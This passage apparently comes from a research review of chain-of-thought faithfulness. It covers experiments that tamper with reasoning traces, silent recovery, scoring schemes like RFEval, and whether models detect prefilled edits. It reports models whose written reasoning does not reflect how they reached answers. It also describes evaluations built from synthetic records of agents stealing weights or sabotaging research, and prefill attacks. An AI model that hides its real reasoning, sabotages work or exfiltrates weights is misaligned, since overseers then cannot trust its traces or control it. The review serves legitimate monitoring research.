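| QwQ-32B | 11.7% | 17.3% |

The formula can roughly estimate both unknowns from two measurements. If the immediate answers give D, R is about 0.70 for the 7B model and 0.57 for the 32B distilled model. A test that allowed an explanation but counted only answers would have made the 7B model look far less dependent on the planted conclusion than it was.

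The method fails for QwQ-32B, where it gives a negative R. That model rarely accepted the planted conclusion, even when it had to answer immediately. The rest of its trace still supported the original answer, so the model may have been using the trace sensibly when it ignored one unsupported sentence at the end.

*Making Reasoning Matter* (2024) treats the question as the cause and the reasoning trace as the mediator, so a high direct effect means that the model relies more on the question than on its reasoning. A model that recovers from a tampered trace by solving the problem again from the question would show this kind of direct effect.

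### Whether the step was needed

A defender of the test can reply that an unchanged answer still shows that the original step wasn't needed. This is correct in a limited sense. If the model reaches 64 with the wrong sign in its trace, it didn't need the correct sign there to reach 64. Someone predicting whether tampering with that step would change the result needs to know this.

Researchers make a mistake when they treat a reasoning step the model didn't need as one it didn't use. A person who loses a page of notes may be able to work out the result again, but the notes may still have played a part the first time. *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025), a benchmark of traces that people have labelled as faithful or unfaithful, describes the older inference in its account of edit-based tests. On this view, if the answer stays the same after an edit, the altered steps are "likely not part of the causal reasoning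 path", which suggests unfaithfulness.

*Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi, 2026) checked a related measure against that benchmark's human labels. The measure removes one step at a time and averages the change in the probability of the model's answer. A large change should indicate a faithful trace. On 633 traces from two small open-weight models, the measure scored 0.349 at telling faithful from unfaithful traces, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, so it tended to rate unfaithful traces as more faithful than faithful ones.

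Among traces with correct answers, the average change was 0.230 for those labelled faithful and 0.405 for those labelled post-hoc. Angdembay and colleagues suggest that a model that has really solved a problem can derive the answer again when a step is missing, whereas a rationalization is tied closely to its answer. The labels are people's judgments of the text, so they can't prove how the models worked, but they do show that insensitivity to a missing step is a bad guide to what people regard as faithful reasoning.

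The results on addition give the reply some support. Kang and colleagues altered steps, let the model continue, and read 60 of the continuations.

| What the model did | Share of 60 continuations | Final answer |
|---|---|---|
| Openly corrected the mistake | 73.3% | Right |
| Followed the mistake | 3.3% | Wrong |
| Added a step to get back to the right sum | 10.0% | Right |
| Worked out a wrong sum but gave the right one | 13.3% | Right |

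An answer-only test would give a change rate of 3.3 percent, which would suggest that the trace hardly matters. Kang and colleagues instead count both open correction and following the mistake as signs that the model uses its trace, which gives about 77 percent. In the remaining cases, the model seems to have already had the sum. For example, it turned 252 + 175 into "252 + 500 − 325", which also equals 427. The researchers point out that some open corrections may also be rationalizations, since a model that already has the sum can easily detect a step that doesn't fit. This is a serious possibility because three-digit addition is easy.

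A further experiment suggests that editing a step can itself make the model stop using it. One trace contains the partial sum 511 twice, first as the result of one addition and then as the start of the next, 511 + 30 = 541. When Kang and colleagues changed only the second copy to 611, the model wrote the matching result, 641, in 21.1 percent of such cases. When they changed both copies in the same way, which kept the trace consistent, the model wrote the matching result every time.

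They then looked at attention, the mechanism that determines how much the model draws on each earlier token. They again changed only the second copy, but forced the model to use attention patterns recorded from unedited traces. The next result followed the altered number 73.3 percent of the time, compared with 14.7 percent when the patterns came from other edited traces. The edit had apparently made the model shift attention away from the altered number.

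If that is right, the reply holds for the edited trace but not for the original, because a step can matter in normal use and lose its influence once someone tampers with it. But this evidence comes mainly from one step in a very simple task. Imposing attention patterns from other problems is also an intervention, and it might create a dependence that the model doesn't normally have.

### What the finding on model size rests on

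Lanham and colleagues also reported that larger models tend to produce less faithful reasoning. Better self-correction can't explain this result, because the size comparison included no inserted mistakes for the models to correct. To save computing time, the researchers instead compared each model's answers with and without a trace.

On seven of the eight benchmarks, the 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer more often than the 175-billion-parameter model when it was allowed to reason. The simplest explanation is that the larger model could already answer more of the questions without reasoning. A test on sums of 2 to 16 numbers supports this, because reasoning changed fewer answers when the models were larger or the sums were easier.

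Bentham and Stringham (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, reproduced the size trend under certain conditions in three other model families. When they adjusted for a model's preference for particular answer choices, smaller models looked much less unfaithful. The adjusted measure was also strongly correlated with accuracy (R² = 0.74; R² is the share of variation explained and is unrelated to the correction rate R). This is a serious objection to using the measure for faithfulness, but it is separate from the problem of recovery.

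Counting corrections as use of the trace can reverse the trend. In another experiment, Xiong and colleagues inserted steps that misstated the answer options. They scored a trace as faithful if the model openly corrected the step and kept its conclusion, or if it followed the step to the conclusion the step implied. On GPQA, the average score rose from 45.5 percent for the 7B distilled model to 57.8 percent for the 32B one. These are different models and a different test, so the result doesn't refute the earlier one. But researchers who make claims about size and faithfulness need to specify how they treated corrections.

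### Repeating the test on newer models

*From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (Jia and Mu, 2026) repeated the mistake-insertion test on two ordinary assistant models (Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B) and one model trained to reason (R1-Distill-Qwen-7B). It tested each model only on questions that model had answered correctly. A language model then judged whether each continuation followed the mistake, openly corrected it, or reached the right answer without comment.

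The first figure in each cell below is the percentage of continuations that followed the mistake to a wrong answer. The figure in brackets also includes continuations that openly corrected the mistake.

| Model | GSM8K (school math) | MMLU (exam questions) | BIG-Bench Hard (difficult reasoning) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 3.9 (5.5) | 22.3 (58.6) | 40.9 (62.6) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.4 (20.2) | 62.8 (92.6) | 65.5 (82.2) |
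| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 5.1 (16.0) | 2.7 (48.7) | 16.8 (59.1) |

If only wrong answers count as use of the reasoning, the distilled model looks almost independent of its reasoning on MMLU, and Llama's rate of use is 23 times as high. When open corrections also count, the distilled model's rate rises to 48.7 percent, and Llama's is less than twice as high. The gap between the two models narrows from 60 percentage points to 44, so the treatment of corrections explains only part of the difference.

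The comparison has weaknesses. For the distilled model, Jia and Mu edited the visible working that follows the thinking block, not the thinking itself. If the thinking was still in the context, the model could have taken the right answer from there. On BIG-Bench Hard, scoring errors inflated the number of wrong answers. Two people checked a sample of the supposed failures and found that 40 percent had reached the right answer without comment.

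The bracketed figures are also less certain than the others. Jia and Mu had the judge reclassify all 15,336 Gemma continuations that had not followed the mistake, using four versions of its instructions. The share classed as ignoring the mistake ranged from 4.0 to 89.2 percent, depending on the version. The people who checked 500 continuations agreed in every case on whether the model had followed the mistake. But they found fewer open corrections than the judge had, so the bracketed figures are probably too high.

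Difficulty had a much larger effect than the type of mistake. Altered numbers led Gemma to a wrong answer in 3.9 percent of cases on GSM8K and 64.5 percent on a harder set of arithmetic problems. Jia and Mu conclude that traces are largely decorative on easy tasks and matter more on hard ones. But a harder problem can both raise D and lower R, since a model that struggles to solve a problem will also struggle to spot a mistake in the trace. Either effect would raise the change rate.

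Gemma's results on GSM8K are the strongest support for the older reading of the test. The judge found that Gemma openly corrected the error in only 1.6 percent of continuations and reached the right answer without comment in 94.5 percent, so written corrections can't explain why so few answers changed. Jia and Mu call these cases "silent bypass" and interpret them as the model ignoring the altered step. They argue that making the model continue the trace prevents it from starting again from the question. But the question is still in the context, and so are the correct steps before the edit. A model could read the wrong number, find the right one a few lines earlier, and use that instead without mentioning it.

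## The view that only unstated recovery is a problem

Another view is that a recovery is a problem only when the model doesn't state it. In the problem about the 5, the user gets the right answer, 64, whether or not the model states its recovery. If the model does state it, an overseer (anyone who reads traces to check on a model) can also see which line the model rejected and why. If it doesn't, the written working still leads to 61, so something outside the text must have determined the answer.

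On this view, recovery counts against a model only when the trace doesn't mention it. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) lists silent error correction among the signs of an unfaithful trace, because such correction implies that the model reached its answer through "computations beyond the narrated steps". A model that responds safely after unsafe reasoning raises a similar concern.

### The experiments behind the distinction

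Researchers used to treat any recovery as a sign of unfaithful reasoning. Yee, Li and colleagues objected in *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) that a model might state the error and redo the work properly, which would not be evidence of unfaithfulness. They called reasoning faithful if the text gives a valid or reasonable argument for the conclusion.

They tested GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 70B on four sets of math word problems. For each model and set, they sampled 300 correct solutions, changed a number that the answer depended on, deleted everything after it, and let the model continue. They removed unsuitable edits by hand. Three students then sorted the recoveries, because the researchers could not get a language model to do it accurately.

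The students used five categories and counted three as faithful: the model pointed out the error, redid the calculation without mentioning the error, or wrote the right number straight after the wrong one. They counted a recovery as unfaithful if nothing in the text accounted for the right answer, or if the model wrote something incoherent on the way to it. Faithful recovery is therefore broader here than stated recovery, since it includes some corrections the model never announced.

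The design comes from psychology, where researchers suspect separate mechanisms if the same change affects two behaviors differently. In one experiment, Yee and colleagues raised the number by either 1 or 101, expecting the model to notice the larger error more easily. In another, they shifted the number by up to 3 and gave the model a reason to expect mistakes, either by scrambling ten characters in an earlier part of the trace or by telling it to watch carefully for errors and fix them. Each cell below gives the percentage of all responses that were faithful recoveries, then the percentage that were unfaithful ones, as simple averages over the four problem sets.

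| Edit | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Opus | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number raised by 1 | 55 / 21 | 3 / 61 | 4 / 44 |
| Number raised by 101 | 87 / 10 | 2 / 87 | 16 / 73 |
| Number shifted by up to 3 | 57 / 20 | 3 / 65 | 4 / 56 |
| The same, with scrambled characters | 71 / 15 | 1 / 98 | 3 / 65 |
| The same, with an instruction to fix mistakes | 64 / 18 | 15 / 60 | 8 / 50 |

All three models recovered more often from large errors. GPT-4 did so mainly through faithful recoveries, and Claude entirely through unfaithful ones.

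The last experiment, run only on GPT-4, varied where the error appeared. A copying error changes a number already given in the question or the earlier working. A calculation error changes a result where it first appears. A propagated error changes a result both where it first appears and where the model next uses it.

| Type of error | Faithful recovery | Unfaithful recovery | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
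| Copying | 66% | 31% | 97% |
| Calculation | 57% | 20% | 77% |
| Propagated | 17% | 25% | 42% |

After a copying error, the right number is still in the text, so the model can notice the mismatch and copy the earlier figure. After a calculation error, it has to work out the result again. A propagated error is even harder to recover from, because the wrong number appears in two lines. In one example, Samantha has $25 more than Carmen's $100, but the edited trace twice lists Samantha's amount as $123. GPT-4 used the wrong figure to work out Daisy's share, then switched to $125 for Samantha without comment, so its total was $2 short.

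Repeating the error cut faithful recoveries by 40 points but hardly changed the average rate of unfaithful ones. Yee and colleagues conclude from contrasts like this that models have two distinct modes of reasoning, only one of which the text captures.

The evidence for two mechanisms is weaker than it appears. Each response can count toward only one of the two rates, so when GPT-4 recovers faithfully 87 percent of the time, the unfaithful rate cannot exceed 13 percent. A single mechanism could also produce much of the pattern if a model detects some errors more strongly than others and comments only on the ones it detects most strongly. Claude's results fit that explanation less well. Scrambled characters raised its total recovery rate from 68 to 99 percent while faithful recoveries became rarer, and the instruction to fix mistakes raised faithful recoveries fivefold with only a small rise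 in the total. So how often a model fixes errors can at least vary separately from how often it explains the fixes.

These results are now mainly of historical interest. None of the three models was a reasoning model in today's sense, and the inserted errors were not typical even of GPT-4, since only 7 of 74 flawed solutions it wrote itself contained a calculation error that carried through. The distinction between stated and unstated recovery is still relevant. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) reports the same range of behavior in other models without reasoning training, from unexplained fixes to remarks such as "the problem states that the discount is 30%, not 50%".

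### How RFEval scores a recovery

RFEval turns the distinction into a formal test. Han and colleagues collected 7,186 problems in seven areas: code, math, logic, tables, biomedical abstracts, law and scientific paper review. For each problem, OpenAI's o3 wrote a flawed passage that argues toward one wrong answer without stating it. GPT-5 screened the passages and rejected about 15 percent. Human reviewers approved 90 percent of a small sample, but only 75 percent of its math passages and 65 percent of its code passages. Twelve open-weight models then answered each problem with and without the passage.

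An output consists of reasoning r, sometimes an explanation e, and an answer a. The stance S of each part is the answer it supports. In the run with the flawed passage r′, the model produces its own reasoning r_new and answer a′. Han and colleagues set two conditions.

Stance consistency (χ) requires each part to support the same answer as the part before it, or else to identify the flaw that justifies the change:

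χ = 1 if, for every pair of neighboring parts u and v, S(u) = S(v) or v identifies a flaw in u; otherwise χ = 0.

Causal influence (κ) requires the passage to have changed the stance of the reasoning or of the answer:

κ = 1 if S(r_new) ≠ S(r) or S(a′) ≠ S(a); otherwise κ = 0.

A model is faithful on a problem if both runs are consistent and κ = 1. The score covers only problems on which the passage opposes the model's usual stance. For a model that usually answers 64 and receives a passage arguing for 61, the formulas give these verdicts:

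| What the model does | χ | κ | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons to 61 and answers 61 | 1 | 1 | Faithful |
| Reasons to 64 without comment and answers 64 | 0 | 0 | Unfaithful |
| Reasons to 61, then answers 64 without comment | 0 | 1 | Unfaithful |
| Rejects the plus sign in its reasoning and answers 64 | 1 | 0 | Unfaithful |
| Reasons to 61, rejects the plus sign in its explanation and answers 64 | 1 | 1 | Faithful |

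The last two rows contain the same correction, but it passes only if the model makes it after the reasoning has ended. A full correction within the trace fails because the model ends up with its usual stance in both places.

Han and colleagues evidently want such corrections to pass. In an example from their appendix, a flawed passage about confessions to the police argues for option C. The model, Magistral Small, objects ("Actually, no!") and settles on A, which Han and colleagues label a faithful self-correction. They don't print the model's usual answer. If it was A, the formula contradicts the label, which is right only if the model usually picks B or D. In another example, a Nemotron model that usually answers A gets a passage arguing for C, points out the mistake and returns to A. By the formula, the passage had no causal influence.

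The appendices repeat the formula without resolving the problem. On the project page, Han and colleagues describe the answer as changing "in the causally expected way", which is a different condition and doesn't obviously cover a return to the usual answer either. GPT-5.1, a closed model, met the causal condition on 97 percent of math problems, although Han and colleagues say it often criticized the inserted passage. If it then went back to its usual answers, κ should have been much lower. The set-up for closed models was different, so this doesn't prove that the researchers used another rule, but it remains unclear how RFEval treats stated recovery.

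The score used by Xiong and colleagues avoids the problem, because it explicitly accepts an open correction that leaves the conclusion unchanged.

### What RFEval found

Across all models and tasks, 50.27 percent of the cases were faithful. Qwen3-32B scored highest at 73.3 percent, followed by the Nemotron model at 68.5. The lowest scores were 32.1 for gpt-oss-20b, 27.5 for gpt-oss-120b and 26.1 for Magistral Small. Size did not reliably predict faithfulness, since the larger Qwen3 model scored much higher than the smaller one but the larger gpt-oss model scored lower. The correlation between accuracy and faithfulness was only 0.09 after the researchers allowed for differences between models and tasks.

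The averages were 24 percent for code, 28 for math, 52 for biomedical abstracts, 58 for tables, logic and paper review, and 70 for law. Han and colleagues suggest that a model can coherently defend several positions on a legal question, but in math and code it has to fix a local error to finish the problem, and often does this without saying so.

The unclear treatment of stated recovery matters most in math and code, where Han and colleagues attribute over half of the failures to a lack of causal influence. If they applied the formula as printed, all of these failures are recoveries, because the passage always opposes the model's usual stance, and a model that keeps that stance must have abandoned the passage. Some may be stated recoveries, which this view would not count as failures.

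In the other five areas, most failures came from inconsistency after the flawed passage. In the gpt-oss models and Magistral Small, at least 80 percent of these breaks in consistency occurred as soon as the model began its own text after the passage. In the 32B R1-Distill model, 63 percent occurred later, between the reasoning and the explanation. A break there is worse for an overseer who reads only the trace, because the trace supports one answer and the user gets another. Inconsistency was rare without a flawed passage, and 99 percent of Qwen3-32B's ordinary outputs were consistent.

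An unexplained change of stance is not always an improvement. In one published example of a "silent correction", a seller advertises an auction without reserve and then withdraws a piano after a low bid. The flawed reasoning is that the seller may do this because a bid is only an offer. The model, gpt-oss-20b, chooses a different option without identifying any flaw, but that option also wrongly lets the seller withdraw the piano.

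The scores also depend on o3, which judged the stances and whether the model had identified a flaw. On the flaw judgments, o3 agreed with human annotators about 94 percent of the time. The annotators agreed with each other less about flaws than about stances (0.70 versus 0.92 on a scale that corrects for chance). The distinction between stated and silent recovery depends on the flaw judgments, so it is less certain than the stance scores.

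Han and colleagues also compared versions of two 7-billion-parameter models that differed mainly in their later training. Some had supervised fine-tuning (training to imitate worked examples), some had reinforcement learning, and some had both.

| Training after the base model | MiMo-7B | Olmo-3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 59.33% | 65.87% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 60.05% | 61.38% |
| Reinforcement learning | 58.74% | not tested |
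| Both | 46.32% | 50.93% |

Adding reinforcement learning to fine-tuning lowered faithfulness by 10 to 14 points. Han and colleagues attribute this to rewards that ignore whether the reasoning is coherent. When they applied one widely available reward for reasoning steps to the R1-Distill models, inconsistent outputs scored slightly higher on average than consistent ones. But reinforcement learning alone barely lowered MiMo's faithfulness, so the reward can't be the whole explanation.

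The published breakdown of failures allows another reading, which is that the MiMo version with both kinds of training simply got better at returning to its usual answer. Failures attributed to a lack of causal influence rose from about 16 percent of the scored problems in the version with reinforcement learning alone to about 37 percent in the version with both, while failures attributed to inconsistency after the passage fell from about 22 to 15 percent. By the printed formula, the extra failures of the first kind are recoveries. Whether they are a loss depends on how often the model explained the return. The two versions were also scored on different sets of problems, because their usual answers differed.

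### Silent recovery in reasoning models

The 32B R1-Distill model's late breaks fit the findings of Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) in *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*. They inserted arithmetic mistakes such as 3 + 4 = 6 into the traces of three R1-Distill models and Qwen3-4B. In one example, the mistake leads the 32B R1-Distill model to conclude $20 in its trace, but it then gives the correct answer, $18.

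On edited grade-school problems, the R1-Distill models recovered silently, giving a right answer after a wrong trace, in 55 to 78 percent of cases, and corrected the mistake in the trace in under 6 percent. On harder competition problems, they still recovered silently in 41 to 59 percent of cases. Qwen3-4B corrected the trace more often, in 43 percent of the easier problems and 82 percent of the harder ones, and recovered silently in 20 and 11 percent.

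Phan and colleagues then tested two simpler explanations. One was that the models had memorized the answers, but silent recovery persisted on newly written problems. The other was that the models ignored the trace and solved the problem again after it. To test this, the researchers hid the question and left only the faulty trace, and silent recovery still persisted. A trace often restates much of the question, so a model could still have started afresh, but only by reading the trace. Something outside the text may well have determined the answer in these cases, but the trace may still have played a part.

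Silent recovery was also rare when nobody had inserted a mistake. A wrong trace led to a right answer in at most 1.9 percent of ordinary outputs, and in under 1 percent for every model but one. Wrong traces were scarce because these models solve nearly all of the problems, but when a trace did reach a wrong conclusion, the answer usually repeated it. An overseer would seldom see this kind of silent recovery in ordinary use, at least on problems like these.

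### Corrections written after the fact

One objection is that a stated correction may be no more revealing than a silent one. As Kang and colleagues noted about their addition problems, a model that already has the answer can easily flag a line that doesn't fit it.

Models carry information about errors that they don't write down. *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Yuan, Su and colleagues, 2026) trained a simple classifier on models' internal activations to predict whether a trace was correct. It scored 0.95 (chance is 0.5), and 0.79 at the first reasoning step. A classifier that saw only the text scored 0.59. When asked to rate their confidence out of 5, the models gave wrong traces an average of 4.55 and correct ones 4.87.

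The right answer can also be present in some form while the text is wrong. *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States* (2026) copied internal activations from one run of a model into another. For almost every problem, at least one of these transfers produced the right answer, even when the original trace had ended in a wrong one. The test is generous because one success among many attempts is enough.

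None of this establishes that written corrections come after the fact. A signal that an error exists may not be what causes the model to correct it. Yuan and colleagues tried four ways of using the signal they found to fix wrong answers, and all four failed. Phan and colleagues had more success with a direction in the activations derived from silent recoveries. Strengthening it made models better at finding mistakes, and weakening it made them worse. However, Phan and colleagues studied inserted errors, while Yuan and colleagues studied errors the models had made themselves.

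A correction written after the fact is still somewhat useful to an overseer, who can check against the question whether the sign should be minus and knows not to rely on the faulty line. But it is weak evidence that the answer depended on the written reasoning, because a model that had already settled on 64 could have written the same correction.

### Dropping a bad step without comment

Silently abandoning a step may also be reasonable. People who spot a slip in their own notes often write the correct figure on the next line without comment. Xiong and colleagues acknowledge that departing from a trace's stated conclusion can improve accuracy when the earlier reasoning was sound. They also found that models handled a misleading step more consistently when it was worded as a reconsideration than when it looked like ordinary reasoning. They suspect that models sometimes overlook ordinary steps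 and continue on the path they were already on. If the rest of the trace supports that path, ignoring one step that conflicts with it may be sensible.

Suppose that after the faulty equation, the model writes 500 + N = 9N − 12, then 8N = 512, and answers 64. Yee and colleagues would count that as faithful because the correct calculation is written out, but Han and colleagues' RFEval would count it as inconsistent because the model never identified the faulty sign. If the model instead goes straight from the faulty equation to 8N = 512, it fails under RFEval and probably under Yee and colleagues' scheme too, since nothing it wrote accounts for that line.

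A reader checking the answer needs a complete written derivation more than a note that an earlier line was wrong. The view is therefore easier to defend if only recoveries without such a derivation count as a problem. The note still helps, because without it the trace contains two conflicting equations, and the reader or an automated monitor has to work out which one the model used.

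## Whether models notice the tampering or only the bad content

The three views depend partly on what triggers a recovery. In the problem about the 5, a model may reject 500 + N = 9N + 12 because the equation contradicts the question, or because the line doesn't read like something the model would have written. The user gets 64 either way, but a tester needs to know which of these triggered the recovery.

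If models only repair wrong content, a tester can insert content that needs no repair, such as a different but valid step. If they recognize foreign text, any edit may change their behavior, even a correct one. Safety evaluations have the same problem when they place a model partway through misconduct to see whether it carries on. A model that stops because it can tell someone else wrote the beginning might still carry on with misconduct it had started itself, in which case the evaluation would overstate how well the model behaves.

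### Questions with no right answer

Wang and colleagues designed their main experiment to separate models' reactions to foreign text from their reactions to bad text. They avoided harmful text because a model that abandons a plan to seize power may just be refusing to help with it. They had GPT-5 write thousands of everyday questions with two options, such as whether to knit a scarf or fold origami. They excluded politics, moral dilemmas and questions of fact, and had 1,527 questions after removing duplicates. Eight models had stable preferences on enough of these questions, with Claude Opus 4.5 showing stable preferences on 652.

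The researchers inserted text into the model's thinking, about the first 25 words of its visible answer, or the conversation history. In the conversation history, the inserted text was a made-up reply followed by a request for one final answer. Each inserted text argued either for or against the model's usual choice. In the standard version, the model itself had written these texts on instruction, so they were fairly close to its own style.

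The researchers measured resistance by having GPT-5 judge whether the model's final position departed from the one in the inserted text. Hedged answers counted as resistance. They then measured detection by asking the model whether anyone had inserted any of its earlier text. The model had to answer "me" or "not me" without reasoning first.

### Detection and resistance

The detection score is balanced accuracy, the average of two success rates:

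balanced accuracy = ½ (share of edited cases answered "not me" + share of unedited cases answered "me").

A model that always answers "me" gets every unedited case right and every edited case wrong, so it scores 50 percent, the same as guessing.

Opus 4.5 scored 67.6 percent on detection when the edited thinking argued against its preference. This score averages the share of edits caught with the share of unedited cases correctly left unflagged. Opus 4.5 had no false positives, so it must have caught about 35 percent of the edits, since (35.2 + 100)/2 = 67.6, but it resisted 48.6 percent of them. It also caught about 35 percent of the edited answers, but only 9 percent of the edited histories. Claude Sonnet 4.5 caught 89 percent of the edits to its thinking, while four of the eight models caught almost no edits of any kind.

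These rates depend heavily on how the question is phrased. Opus caught 95 percent of the edits to its thinking with the most effective prompt, and fewer when the question didn't mention prefill attacks.

Across all models, kinds of tampering and directions, the correlation between detection and resistance was 0.08, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. A model's detection score therefore barely predicts how often it resists. With edited answers, Opus flagged the edit but followed it in 28 percent of cases, and resisted without flagging it in 12 percent. With edited histories, it flagged but followed the edit in 4 percent of cases, and resisted without flagging it in 28 percent.

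This correlation compares averages, and the two measures can still be related within one model. The published rates for Opus's edited thinking imply roughly this breakdown:

| | Flagged the edit | Did not flag it |
|---|---|---|
| Resisted | 24% | 25% |
| Followed | 11% | 40% |

Opus resisted about two thirds of the edits it flagged and less than two fifths of the others. But detection may not have caused the resistance, because Opus was asked about tampering only after it had answered. A model that has already returned to its usual choice has an extra clue, which is that its reasoning argues for one option and its answer gives the other. When Opus was free to explain its verdicts, it cited this kind of contradiction for 16 percent of the thinking edits and 50 percent of the histories it flagged.

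In many recoveries, the model never acknowledged the inserted reasoning. In one trial, that reasoning leaned toward knitting, but Opus finished the sentence, closed the thinking block and picked origami without explaining the switch. A language model classified 596 continuations in which the model had resisted the inserted position. It labeled 40 percent as not acknowledging that position and 63 percent as containing a phrase such as "actually" or "on reflection". The two labels were supposed to be mutually exclusive, but their shares add up to more than 100 percent, so the figures are approximate.

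### Why style affects one and preference the other

Wang and colleagues also had four other models reword the inserted texts without changing their arguments, then estimated how much foreign wording and an unwelcome argument each affected the two measures. The figures below are odds ratios. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. A ratio of 5 means that a factor multiplies the odds by five, and a ratio of 1 means that it has no effect.

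| Model | Detection: foreign wording | Detection: argues against preference | Resistance: foreign wording | Resistance: argues against preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7 | 1.7 | 1.6 | 32.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.7 | 1.8 | 1.1 | 16.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 22.7 | 1.7 | 0.7 | 6.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.0 | 3.7 | 0.6 | 13.5 |

For the Claude models, style mattered most in whether they detected edits, and preference mattered most in whether they resisted them. Opus's ratio of 1.6 shrinks to about 1.1 after accounting for differences between questions. Gemini 3 Flash is an exception, because foreign wording didn't help it detect edits.

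A likely reason is that the two measures involve different tasks. A model can judge who wrote a passage by comparing the wording with its own, but it doesn't need to know the author to choose between knitting and origami. The question is still in the context, so whatever normally makes the model choose origami can still lead it back to that choice.

Two further results fit this explanation. Opus resisted more on questions where its preference was more consistent, but it detected no more edits on them. On 331 high-stakes questions about morality and traits such as power-seeking, its resistance to edited thinking rose from 48.7 to 86.8 percent, while its balanced accuracy fell from 67.2 to 52.7 percent, close to chance. It almost never disowned the inserted text while resisting it. After an inserted reply argued that waking a niece for school was immoral, Opus reversed the verdict but treated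 the bad argument as its own mistake, saying its first response had been "overthinking it to an absurd degree".

Imitating a model's style makes edits much harder for it to detect. When the researchers based the inserted texts on five samples of Opus's normal replies, its detection rate fell from 34 to 6 percent for thinking, from 35 to 0 percent for answers, and from 9 to 0 percent for histories. Sonnet 4.5's rate for thinking fell from 89 to 4 percent. Resistance also fell in all three Claude models, though by less, so style may affect it somewhat too.

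An important limitation of the results on thinking is that the researchers turned off the closed models' native reasoning and gave them an imitation thinking block with visible tags. In 97 percent of the thinking edits that Opus flagged and explained, it cited an unusual structure, mostly the visible tag, which would not be unusual in a native trace. The tag may have inflated the 67.6 percent detection rate, but it can't be the only cue, because detection fell to 6 percent when the style matched better and the tag was still there.

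### Edits to native reasoning traces

The best evidence on native traces comes from Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026), *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?* They tested four large open-weight reasoning models (GPT-OSS-120B, Kimi K2.5, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3-235B) on science, mathematics and general exam questions. They edited half of the traces and told the models that tampering was possible. In early trials without this warning, the models detected edits no better than chance.

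Despite the warning, the models usually did only slightly better than chance, and often the difference was not statistically significant, even when the edits were drastic. On most of the science and general exam questions, they couldn't reliably tell when the second half of their trace was missing. They did little better when the whole trace came from another model. On 200 questions, a score has to be about seven points from 50 percent to be significant, so the tests could have missed a weak ability. When the models had to report tampering while still reasoning, they did about as well or worse.

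Napa and colleagues then tested whether the models had special knowledge of their own writing. They gave each model traces from other models, some of them edited, and found no significant difference between how well it spotted these edits and edits to its own traces. They conclude that the models notice oddities in reasoning in general and don't rely on a sense of their own style.

The edits that models could locate support this. When told that someone had inserted an irrelevant step, the models identified it in 42.5 to 89.5 percent of general exam questions. They found a missing or reworded step in only a few percent. When the inserted step was relevant to the problem but didn't follow from the previous step, they found it much less often than chance would predict.

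An earlier informal study by Cywiński, Bussmann and colleagues, *Current LLMs seem to rarely detect CoT tampering* (2025), had similar findings. According to Napa and colleagues, it edited the traces of DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B on math problems, and the models rarely flagged the edits. The models were more likely to notice edits that contradicted their instructions or affected a decision.

So the open-weight models seem to detect strange content far more than they detect text they didn't write. Claude's stronger results could come from a real difference between models, the visible tags, or the use of preference questions instead of exam problems.

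### Reactions that models don't report

A model may react to foreign text without being able to report it. G. and Lindsey measured this through entropy, the uncertainty in a model's prediction of the next token:

H = −Σ p(v) log p(v),

where the sum covers every possible next token v. H is near zero when one token is almost certain and grows as the probability spreads over more of them.

Five assistant models read replies written by themselves and by one another. Every model had its lowest entropy on its own replies. The gap was almost absent in models with about 2 billion parameters and largest in those with about 70 billion. It was also missing from a base model, which hadn't yet been trained to be an assistant. Part of the cause is that a surprising token makes a model less certain about what comes next, and a model's own text is less surprising to it.

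Explicit reports seem to work differently. Llama-3.1-70B usually selects a topic before it starts replying to a request such as "Think of a food". When researchers started the reply with "Haggis is", the model could report afterwards that someone had supplied the opening. It mostly stopped reporting this when they replaced its stored representation of the request with one from a request to describe haggis, even if they made the swap after the reply was complete. The model was apparently comparing the reply with what the request had led it to plan. Its internal signals for surprise and entropy did not affect its reports.

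This is a problem for testers, because a model that answers "me" may still be less certain than it would be after its own text. G. and Lindsey warn that behavior after a prefill therefore differs from natural behavior. They also think the same signal could help defend against prefill attacks. But a less certain model doesn't necessarily change its answer, and they didn't test whether higher entropy leads to recovery.

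### Evaluations that begin with misconduct

Wang and colleagues also looked for prefill awareness in a safety evaluation. They used 500 synthetic records of AI agents engaged in misconduct such as stealing model weights or sabotaging research. They cut each record near the end and had a model continue as if the earlier actions were its own. GPT-5.2 avoided further misconduct in about 94 percent of cases, and the much older Claude 3 Haiku in about 58 percent.

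When the researchers asked afterwards who had written the earlier messages, Opus 4.5 denied writing them in 88 percent of cases. The experiment had no control, so we can't tell whether Opus recognized that the text wasn't its own or would deny any misconduct, including its own. A control would require records of similar misconduct that Opus had really committed, and those are hard to obtain.

*Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?* (2026) provides some evidence that models notice only the bad content. None of the ten open-weight models it tested could reliably recognize that a prefill attack had produced their harmful output. Their limited ability to do so came mainly from the mechanism they use to refuse requests. When the researchers disabled a direction in the models' activations linked to refusal, the ability collapsed in all six models they tried this on. Disabling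 a random direction also weakened it somewhat, so the ability probably doesn't depend on refusal alone.

When the records are harmless, researchers can run a proper control by showing a model its own work. Wang and colleagues did this with software repair tasks and simulated conversations. With one wording of the question about authorship, Opus 4.5 scored 80 percent on the software tasks and 52 percent on the conversations, while GPT-5.2 scored 41 percent on the software tasks and 74 percent on the conversations. If the models had a general ability to recognize their own work, their scores would not vary this much between settings.

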